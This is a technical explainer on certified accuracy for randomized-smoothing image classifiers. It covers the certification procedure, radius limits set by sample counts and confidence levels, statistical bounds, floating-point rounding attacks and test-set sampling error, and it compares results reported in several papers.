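# Certified accuracy: how it is reported and why results from different papers are hard to compare

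## What certified accuracy measures and how a smoothed classifier earns it

Certified accuracy measures how well a classifier resists small, deliberate changes to its input. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is also a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the radius, can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

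Researchers want such proofs because a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network give a completely different answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed this and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. A network that labels a photograph "panda" may label a copy that looks identical as some other animal. The difference between the two images is an adversarial perturbation. More than a decade of work has not removed the weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small bounded perturbations as a toy problem that is still largely unsolved.

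### Surviving an attack and having a proof

One way to test a classifier's robustness is to attack it. A researcher fixes a maximum perturbation size and runs a program that searches, for every test image, for a perturbation that produces a wrong answer. The share of images for which the program finds none is called robust accuracy under attack, or empirical robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another.

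A failed search for adversarial examples proves very little. A high score may reflect a strong defense or merely a weak attack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that there is no way to tell which from the score. On one of the RobustBench leaderboards, the same MeanSparse model has 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under a different attack. That drop is small for this field, where stronger attacks have broken many defenses outright.

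Certified accuracy errs in the other direction, by underestimating robustness. A proof covers every perturbation within the size limit, including those that only a future attack would find. For a given model and limit, the true robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere between the certified accuracy and the higher, empirical accuracy measured under attack. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defense against attackers who paste a patch over part of an image, reports that empirical accuracy fell significantly when the attack ran for 200 iterations instead of 100 and tried ten patch locations instead of one. The certified accuracy stayed the same because it doesn't depend on which attack is used, and no attack allowed by the threat model can push the empirical accuracy below it. A wide gap between the two figures can mean that the attack was too weak or the proof too conservative, and often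 both.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that the guarantee is local. Each proof covers the surroundings of one input, and the test-set percentage only estimates how often a new input would get the same protection. The guarantee also covers only changes within a set mathematical distance of the original image. Rando and colleagues regard robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or replaces the background.

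### The smoothing guarantee

It is hard to prove things about a large neural network because its decision boundary is too complicated to analyze directly. Randomized smoothing instead builds a second classifier around the network and proves something about that one. Two earlier groups had derived guarantees for this construction, but their radii were smaller than they could have been, and Cohen and colleagues then derived the exact radius.

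A smoothed classifier is built from an ordinary neural network, called the base classifier. To classify an image, it adds independent Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to each input value and runs the base classifier on the result. It repeats this with fresh noise and returns the class the base classifier gives most often. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level and is the same for every image. An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly because it wasn't trained on any, so researchers usually train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images.

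Now let $p_A$, the top-class probability, be the probability that the base classifier returns its most frequent class on noisy copies of one input, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here R is the certified radius. The size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. So $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is about 2.05 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is about 3.09. The value grows without limit as p approaches 1, but slowly.

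In practice almost nobody estimates $p_B$ separately. All the classes other than the top one share a probability of $1 - p_A$, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. Putting $1 - p_A$ in place of $p_B$ gives the usual short form:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The README for the paper's code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives an example in which the base classifier answers "panda" on 98% of the noisy copies and "gibbon" on the other 2%. The smoothed classifier is then certain to answer "panda" for every perturbation smaller than 2.05σ.

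The short form gives the same radius as the full formula in that example because the gibbon takes all the remaining votes. When the remaining votes scatter, the short form can give a much smaller radius. With $p_A$ = 0.7, $p_B$ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.45 and the short one 0.26. Cohen and colleagues accept the smaller radius because, in their experience, most of the votes outside the top class go to a single other class.

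Why should the formula be true? The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. An attacker who shifts the image by some perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud with it. Before the shift, 98% of the cloud lay in the region that the base classifier labels "panda", and the question is how much of it can leave. Nobody knows the shape of that region, so the proof assumes the worst shape possible. Among all regions that contain 98% of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat edge at right angles to the direction of the shift. (This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) Even there, the panda region keeps a share of

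$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ reverses the lookup and turns a point on the axis back into a share. A shift of one σ leaves "panda" with at least 85% of the votes. A shift of 2.05σ brings the worst case down to exactly half, and there the guarantee stops.

This argument doesn't depend on the design of the base classifier, so smoothing works with networks of any size. The formula also gives the largest radius that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can guarantee. For any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ has a smoothed version that changes its answer. Real networks are seldom this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found a successful perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. The smoothed classifier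 is therefore probably robust beyond its certified radius on many images, although the failed attacks don't prove it.

### The CERTIFY procedure

The theorem assumes $p_A$ is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows for one image.

1. Run the base classifier on $n_0$ = 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class. This is the guess.
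2. Run it on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class. Ignore which other classes appear.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of the guessed class, with a failure probability of α = 0.001. In other words, the chance that the bound comes out above the true probability is at most one in a thousand.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means returning no class and no radius.

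The values of $n_0$, n and α are the defaults from the 2019 paper.

Step 2 uses fresh samples because the class that comes first in a small sample leads partly by chance, and counting the same votes again would inflate the estimate of its probability. The guess needs only a few samples, since the base classifier tends to put most of its votes on one class. A wrong guess does little harm, because any class other than the true favorite has a probability of at most one half, and the procedure will then nearly always abstain.

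The bound in step 3 is one-sided because it only needs to guard against overestimating $p_A$, which would give a radius too large to guarantee. Underestimating $p_A$ only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. The step uses the standard Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the lowest value of $p_A$ at which a vote count this high or higher would occur at least one time in a thousand.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the guessed class gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, a share of 0.99. The lower bound on $p_A$ is a little less, about 0.989, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 2.29, or roughly 1.15. If $p_A$ were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so the uncertainty from sampling reduces the radius very little for this image.

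Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. They certified 500 images, or about 15 hours of computation. At the same pace, the full evaluation set of 50,000 would have taken about two months.

### From single images to a table row

CERTIFY gives each test image either a class and a radius or an abstention. Certified accuracy at radius r is then a matter of counting. It is the share of test images for which the procedure returned the correct class and a radius of at least r:

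$$\text{certified accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } R_i \ge r\right]$$

N is the number of test images, $y_i$ is the true label of image i, $\hat{y}_i$ is the class that the procedure returned, and $R_i$ is the radius. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Recent work, such as *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer family of networks, still computes certified accuracy from the same quantities. Some authors prefer to call it "verified robust accuracy".

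Here is an invented test set of five images, all certified at σ = 0.5 with the default settings.

| Image | Votes for the guessed class | Lower bound | Radius | Correct class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 | yes |
| 2 | 97,000 | 0.968 | 0.93 | no |
| 3 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | yes |
| 4 | 75,000 | 0.746 | 0.33 | yes |
| 5 | 50,300 | 0.498 | abstains | – |

At radius 0.25, images 1, 3 and 4 qualify, so the certified accuracy is 60%. At radius 0.5, image 4 no longer qualifies, and the certified accuracy falls to 40%. At radius 1.0, only image 1 qualifies, and it falls to 20%. A paper would print these results as one row of a table: 60, 40, 20.

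Image 2 never counts toward certified accuracy because its prediction, though quite robust, is wrong. Image 5 narrowly fails to be certified. Its guessed class won more than half of the votes, but the lower bound fell just short of one half.

A certified accuracy curve plots the same count at every radius instead of only three. With five images, the curve is a staircase that steps down at 0.33, 0.63 and 1.15. With hundreds or thousands, the steps are too small to see and the curve looks smooth.

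On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy of 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and 0% at 2.0. Accuracy drops to zero at 2.0 because 100,000 noisy copies are too few to certify that radius at this noise level, even if every vote agrees. The README in the Ecosyste.ms copy has 38% and 28% where the paper has 37% and 29%. Neither document explains the mismatch, but each of the 500 test images accounts for 0.2 percentage points, and a change in one image would be enough to make either figure round differently.

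Other methods produce deterministic certificates, which require no random sampling. An algorithm such as a neural network verifier analyzes the network's weights to try to prove that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. Certified accuracy is still the share of test images with a correct answer and a proof, but there is no sample count or failure probability.

For a smoothed classifier, a published figure depends on the trained network and also on these choices:

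- the number of noisy copies per image, n
- the failure probability, α
- the treatment of abstentions, and the meaning of "clean accuracy" in the column next to the certified figures
- the pixel scale and the norm in which the authors state the radius
- the noise level behind each column of the table
- the single summary number, if there is one, that stands in for the whole curve
- the baseline from which the authors calculate their improvement

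## How the number of samples and the confidence level limit the radius

The largest radius that CERTIFY can report depends only on the sample count n, the failure probability α and the noise level σ, no matter how robust the smoothed classifier is.

### The largest reportable radius

Even if the base classifier gives all n noisy copies of an image the same class, which is the best possible outcome, the top-class probability may be less than 1. With n = 100,000, a base classifier that errs on one noisy copy in a million would still give every copy the same class about nine times in ten.

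A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability $p^n$. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the p at which that chance is exactly α, so it solves $p^n = \alpha$. The solution is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and putting it into the radius formula gives the largest reportable radius:

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

At the usual α of 0.001, the formula gives these values.

| Samples per image (n) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
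|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The limit rises slowly because the tail of the bell curve thins out faster and faster. Reporting a radius of 1σ takes 40 unanimous votes, 2σ about 300, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is right only as an order of magnitude. At their speed of 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, classifying 24 million copies of one ImageNet image would take more than seven hours.

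### Why the curves fall to zero

This limit is why published tables contain columns of zeros. The table below shows the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, in percent, with the limit next to each noise level.

| Noise level | Largest reportable radius | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
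| 0.50 | 1.91 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

In each row, the zeros appear only at radii above the limit. The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, follow the same pattern. At σ = 0.12 the limit is 0.46, and certified accuracy falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to 0% at radius 0.5.

The plotted curve drops abruptly to zero after 3.81σ because all images with a unanimous vote receive exactly that radius. A single dissenting vote in 100,000 lowers the radius to 3.74σ, so the height of the final drop is the share of test images that the classifier got right unanimously. Those are the images on which it is most robust. A zero in the table therefore means that the sample was too small to certify that radius at that noise level, and is not evidence that an attack of that size would succeed.

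The limit can also be used to check published numbers. In the summary table near the front of their paper, Cohen and colleagues list 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with noise level σ = 0.50. This must be an error, because their settings allow no radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The detailed table in their appendix lists the 19% under σ = 1.00. The clean accuracy beside it in the summary, 57%, is also for the wrong noise level and should be 44%.

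### Why n matters more than α

The sample count n affects the bound $\alpha^{1/n}$ much more than the failure probability α does. For large n, the gap between the bound and 1 is very nearly $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, which is inversely proportional to n but depends only logarithmically on α.

Relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.05 at n = 100,000 raises the largest reportable radius from 3.81σ to 4.01σ, a gain of 5%, but means accepting fifty times as many wrong certificates. Taking 2.3 times as many samples would achieve the same gain without weakening the guarantee. Tightening α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the limit only to 3.64σ, while keeping α at 0.001 and cutting n from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers it to 3.20σ.

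Both settings matter less when the vote isn't unanimous, as is the case for most images. The image in the earlier example, with 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, had a certified radius of 1.15 with 100,000 samples. With the same share of the votes, its radius would be 1.11 with 10,000 samples, 0.99 with 1,000 and 0.67 with 100. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 at n = 100,000 changes the radius by less than 1%.

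Cohen and colleagues plotted how n and α affect certified accuracy for an ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, and concluded that it is not very sensitive to α. They projected the effect of n by assuming that each class would keep its share of the votes, rather than rerunning the procedure with other sample counts. For larger n, this assumption is too optimistic for images with a unanimous vote, since a larger sample may well include a few votes for other classes.

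Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, ran the procedure at different sample counts on the classifiers released by Cohen and colleagues. They argue that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. Whether that holds depends on the starting number of samples. In their measurements, going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 30%, depending on the dataset and noise level, and going from 10,000 to 100 reduced it by 45% to 56%.

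They also derive a rule of thumb. With n samples, the lower bound falls short of $p_A$ by about $z\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)/n}$, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. For values of $p_A$ above 0.8, the resulting loss of radius is close to the same percentage everywhere, so the average radius is roughly

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

times what unlimited sampling would give. That is a loss of 2% at 100,000 samples, 5% at 10,000, 16% at 1,000 and 51% at 100. By this rule a hundredfold cut from 100,000 to 1,000 costs about 15%, which fits the claim, while the same cut from 10,000 to 100 costs about half.

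An average conceals what happens at large radii, though. The rule rests on a normal approximation that breaks down when the vote is nearly unanimous, so it misses the largest reportable radius altogether. At σ = 0.5, a researcher who drops from 100,000 samples to 1,000 loses about 15% of the average radius and the whole of the column at radius 1.5, where Cohen and colleagues had 29%. (The average itself still depends on n, which matters for papers that report it as their single summary number.)

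### A comparison at unequal sample counts

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built a base classifier from two existing networks. A diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans up the picture, and an ordinary image classifier then labels it. They reported 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

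They used 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 but only 10,000 on ImageNet, probably to limit computation. With 1,000 test images and three noise levels, 10,000 samples per image already require 30 million runs of both networks. They took the baseline figures in their comparison table from the original papers, and at least those of Cohen and colleagues are based on 100,000 samples.

How much this matters depends on the ratio of the radius to σ. The next table shows how many votes an image can lose and still be certified. It assumes α = 0.001 because Carlini and colleagues do not state a value.

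| Radius | Votes an image may lose, n = 10,000 | Votes an image may lose, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 182 (1.8%) | about 2,130 (2.1%) |
| 3σ | 3 (0.03%) | about 100 (0.10%) |
| 3.5σ | cannot be certified | 9 (0.009%) |

The headline result, at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, is in the first row. The two requirements in that row are so close that the smaller sample can have lowered the result only slightly.

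The difference is large at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0. If the base classifier misclassifies one in 1,000 noisy copies of an image, it would make about 100 errors in 100,000 samples, and the image would just reach radius 3.0. With 10,000 samples, it would make about 10 errors, and the certified radius would be about 2.82. The image would therefore count at radius 3.0 in a baseline's evaluation but not in Carlini and colleagues' evaluation.

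Their method also does worst at this radius, scoring 13.1% against 23.4% for the best baseline in their table. (In the text they give the shortfall as 7 points, which matches the baselines at 20% but not the two that score higher.) They suspect that the diffusion model "hallucinates" on very noisy images, inventing details that belong to another class, and do not mention the sample count.

The small sample is probably not the main explanation. Radius 1.5 at σ = 0.5 is also 3σ, so an image there may lose the same three votes in 10,000. At that radius their method scores 38.1%, within two points of the best baseline at 39.8%, so the small sample is unlikely to account for a ten-point deficit in another column. Clean accuracy also drops from 77.1% at σ = 0.5 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0, which fits their view that heavy noise is the problem.

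But the small sample did lower their scores in both columns. At radius 1.5, where the gap is only 1.7 points, it may have determined the ranking. The size of the effect can't be calculated from the published table, because it depends on how many images have between 0.03% and 0.10% of their votes going to the wrong class. Measuring it would require a rerun with 100,000 samples.

### Other ways to compute the bound

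Two researchers with the same network, n and α can still report different radii if they use different methods to compute a bound from the votes.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a vote count is a whole number, so the bound can take only n + 1 different values. For most values of $p_A$, the actual probability of an overestimate is therefore below α. The largest possible bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the probability is zero for any $p_A$ above that. This is the case for the most robust images, even though α = 0.001 would allow an overestimate once in a thousand times.

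Voráček recovers the unused allowance by adding a random draw. After counting the votes, the researcher picks a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose a point between the bound for the observed count and the bound for one more vote. For a unanimous vote, the bound is $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$. With W = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, and smaller draws give a higher one. At n = 100,000, the standard method gives every unanimous image a radius of 3.81σ. With the random draw, half of these images get a radius above 3.84σ and one in ten gets more than 3.91σ. If W falls below α, the bound reaches 1 and the radius is infinite. This happens once in a thousand draws, so it stays within the permitted error.

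Voráček proves that no valid interval can be tighter than this one. The practical gain is small except at the largest radii, where the curve now falls gradually instead of abruptly. A drawback is that two people with identical vote counts will report different radii because W is random, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone redraws W until a large radius appears.

A larger gain can come from bounding the runner-up's probability $p_B$ separately and using the full radius formula instead of the usual shortcut. An image can then receive a certificate even when $p_A$ is below one half. On a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1, Voráček measured an average certified radius of 0.61 this way, 22% larger than the 0.50 obtained with the shortcut on the same network.

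The two bounds must share the failure probability α, and researchers disagree about how to divide it. Voráček splits α into two parts, one for each bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call this an error. They argue that α must be divided by the number of classes, because nobody knows beforehand which class will be the runner-up. On ImageNet, that means a failure probability of one in a million for each class.

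Their objection is reasonable when a method uses the same votes both to pick the top class and to bound its probability. It seems weaker when the method first picks the top class with a separate batch of samples, as CERTIFY does. The true runner-up is then a fixed class, though an unknown one. The researcher computes an upper bound for the rival with the most votes. That rival has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its bound is at least as high as the true runner-up's would be. Splitting α into two shares therefore seems to be enough.

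Delattre and colleagues propose a compromise called class partitioning. They use 100 initial samples to sort the classes into the top class, the runner-up, and a merged group of all the others. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, they move classes out of it one at a time into their own groups. They then draw the main sample and divide α by the number of groups, typically between three and five, instead of by 1,000. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, they report that this method does well over the whole range of radii, while the two older methods each do well over only part of it.

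Dividing α also lowers the largest reportable radius. When all 10,000 samples vote for the same class, the standard procedure can certify a radius of up to 3.20σ. Splitting α into two equal shares lowers this limit to 3.17σ, and splitting it into four lowers it to 3.15σ. Dividing α among 1,000 classes brings the limit just below 3σ, so at σ = 1 every entry in a column for radius 3.0 would be zero.

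### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fixing n in advance wastes samples on some images, where ten votes out of 100,000 are enough to see that no certificate is possible. On other images, 100,000 votes fall just short, and the researcher cannot simply draw more and test again because the first test has already used up the permitted failure probability.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, updated as the votes come in, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − α. The researcher can therefore check the interval as often as desired and stop sampling at any point.

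One version recomputes the interval only at widely spaced sample sizes, such as each time the sample doubles, and assigns each new interval a smaller share of α, with the shares adding up to α. Another version treats the votes as a betting game. For every candidate value of $p_A$, it imagines a gambler placing bets that would be fair if that value were true. The researcher rules the value out when the gambler's money has grown by a factor of 1/α, because the probability of this happening in a fair game is at most α.

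Voráček tested the idea by counting how many samples were needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image could be certified at a given radius with σ = 1, and compared the results with an earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues. That scheme tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 samples, and gives each attempt a quarter of α.

| Method | Average samples, r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
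| Four fixed steps (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence, spaced looks | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three need far fewer than 100,000 samples. The differences between them are less certain: when Voráček retrained the network and repeated the experiment, the advantage of betting over the four fixed steps shrank from a factor of 3.7 to 1.9 at radius 0.5, and from 2.2 to 1.2 at radius 2.0.

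Adaptive sampling procedures test whether an image can be certified at one radius and stop as soon as the result is clear. They give a valid certified accuracy at that radius but no meaningful curve beyond it. The average sample count doesn't determine the largest reportable radius. In the four-step scheme, for example, the last step sets that limit, although most images finish earlier. Its 120,000 votes at a quarter of α allow 3.81σ, the same as the standard 100,000 votes at the full α.

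### Settings in different papers

The papers discussed so far used these settings. The last column matters because a small test subset adds a separate sampling error.

| Paper | Dataset | n | Samples for the initial guess (n₀) | α | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 500 |
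| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | not stated | not stated | 10,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 10,000 | not stated | not stated | 1,000 |
| Seferis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 25 to 100,000 | no separate batch | 0.001 | 500 each |
| Voráček, interval-width test | CIFAR-10 | varies by image | not stated | 0.001 | 500 |
| Delattre and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
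| Delattre and colleagues | ImageNet | 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 500 |

Every paper here that states α uses 0.001, but the sample count, which affects the radius more, differs by a factor of ten between papers that report on the same dataset. Unlike CERTIFY, the pseudocode of Seferis and colleagues uses the same batch of votes to pick the class and to bound its probability.

The number of samples needed also depends on what a researcher estimates from the votes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, estimate both the top-class probability and its gradient, which is how fast that probability changes as the image moves in each direction. Knowing the gradient rules out some of the worst cases that the standard proof has to allow for, so they can certify a larger region. The obvious way to estimate a gradient from votes takes prohibitively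 many samples, so they designed more efficient estimators.

The gradient helps most when $p_A$ is low and adds little when the vote is nearly unanimous, which is where a larger sample helps most. Under the standard formula with α = 0.001, going from 100,000 samples to a million would raise the largest reportable radius from 3.81σ to 4.35σ. At σ = 0.25, this is an increase from 0.95 to 1.09, so a network that scores zero at radius 1.0 with 100,000 samples could score above zero with a million.

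## What the stated 99.9% confidence covers

The 99.9% confidence that papers quote (α = 0.001) covers only the sampling error in the certificate for a single image. A certified accuracy in a table also has error because the researcher tested a limited number of images and often trained the network only once. For ImageNet results, the choice of test images usually matters far more than the sampling error in the certificates.

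### Approximate certified accuracy

The true certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier is the share of test images on which it is correct and robust at the stated radius. Since sampling can only estimate this share, Cohen and colleagues call the figure they get from CERTIFY "approximate certified accuracy". Many later papers leave out the word "approximate".

The approximate figure can be too low, because CERTIFY fails to certify robust images when the bound is too low, or too high, because some certificates may be false. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10 in a test of 10,000 images and at most 0.5 in a test of 500. The chance of at least one false certificate in a 500-image test is at most about 39%.

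False certificates are probably much rarer than one in a thousand. An image has that high a chance of a false certificate only if its top-class probability is right at the edge of what the radius requires. For example, a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a probability of 0.8413. An image with a true probability of 0.84 supports a radius of 0.497, and the chance that 100,000 samples certify it at 0.5 is about one in 90,000. So nearly all false certificates overstate the radius only slightly. Even then, the classifier may be robust at the stated radius, because the formula assumes the worst case.

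Cohen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy of the whole test set. Let $\hat{A}$ be the approximate certified accuracy on m images, and let ρ be the chance of error that the researcher accepts for the set as a whole. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\hat{A} - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

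The first α subtracts the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for there being more than expected. With α and ρ both at 0.001, a result of 49% on 500 images becomes 48.0%, and 43% on 10,000 images becomes 42.8%.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" leaves the correction for possibly wrong certificates out of its tables for simplicity. When the paper plots accuracy with and without the correction for an ImageNet classifier, the two curves almost overlap. The correction lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on 500 images, but it is the same for every model tested with the same settings. Leaving it out therefore seems reasonable, since it hardly affects a comparison. The corrected accuracy is a lower bound that holds for only one radius at a time, not for a whole curve.

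A researcher who wants 99.9% confidence that all the certificates in a test are valid can divide α by the number of images. This reduces the radii only slightly. For 10,000 images, α becomes one in ten million, and the largest reportable radius with 100,000 samples falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. An image with 99% of the votes loses about 1% of its radius.

### Rounding errors

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers store numbers to a limited precision and round the results. α makes no allowance for this.

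Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits floating-point rounding. It takes a number, subtracts a constant a, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number. In exact arithmetic the output would always be 1, but on a computer it is almost always 1 for numbers made by adding noise to a and only 46% of the time for numbers made by adding noise to 0. With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies the output 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a. This certificate is false because the smoothed classifier returns 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

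The smoothing proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies that two nearby images can produce. Rounding leaves traces of the original image in the last digits of a noisy copy, and an image has thousands of values to check. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image there is another, differing by at most 2/255 in each value, that could also produce a given noisy copy of the first with a chance of at most about 2 in 10 million. A base classifier could therefore, in principle, recognize which image a noisy copy came from. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1.

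That classifier had the test images built into it. They worry that a dishonest company could do the same to pass a certification test on known images. They found no substantial problem for ordinary networks. Their sound procedure rounds the noisy values to a fixed grid and draws them directly from a rounded bell curve, using random integers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 samples each, its certified accuracy differed from the standard procedure's by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images.

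For another network, which they certified with only 10,000 samples, one entry differed by a full point, at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, where an image can lose only three votes and still qualify. The two procedures drew different noise, so running the standard procedure twice would probably have produced some of these differences too.

To save time, they reused one set of noise for all images. Drawing fresh noise with the sound procedure would have raised the time per image from 9.9 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. Each certificate is still valid at its own confidence level, but one unlucky set of noise can produce many false certificates together. The formula for the whole test set no longer applies because it assumes independent errors, but dividing α by the number of images still works.

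*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), a separate report of rounding failures, is less convincing. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein attacked a small smoothed network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They looked for perturbations within the certified radius that changed the network's answer, and reported how often they found one.

| Noise level | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
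| 3.0 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5.0 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7.0 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

The steep fall from the first column to the second suggests that most of these cases are sampling errors, since a larger sample should not help much if rounding were the cause. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and point to two likely flaws. First, a certificate applies to the true smoothed classifier, but Jin and colleagues took the simple majority of the sampled votes as the answer at the perturbed image. Second, they tried 1,000 slightly different perturbations per image and counted a success if any of them changed the majority.

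Suppose the original class still has a true probability of 55% at the perturbed image. The certificate is then correct, but another class will win the majority of 100 votes about 13% of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 votes, this would practically never happen. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the probabilistic nature of the guarantee.

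### The choice of test images

A test set is a sample, and another sample of images would give a different certified accuracy. For a certified accuracy A measured on N randomly chosen images, the usual 95% interval is

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

The next table gives its half-width in percentage points.

| Test images | A = 50% | A = 20% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |
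| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.8 | ±0.6 |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | ±0.4 | ±0.3 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has an interval from about 45% to 53%, and their 12% at radius 3.0 has an interval from about 9% to 15%. The second interval is narrower in percentage points but much wider relative to the result. Only certifying more images would reduce this error; taking more noise samples per image would not.

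On CIFAR-10 they certified all 10,000 test images, so the choice of test images adds no uncertainty, and the ±1 point applies only to a claim about new images of the same kind. On ImageNet, the interval also has to account for the 49,500 evaluation images they did not certify.

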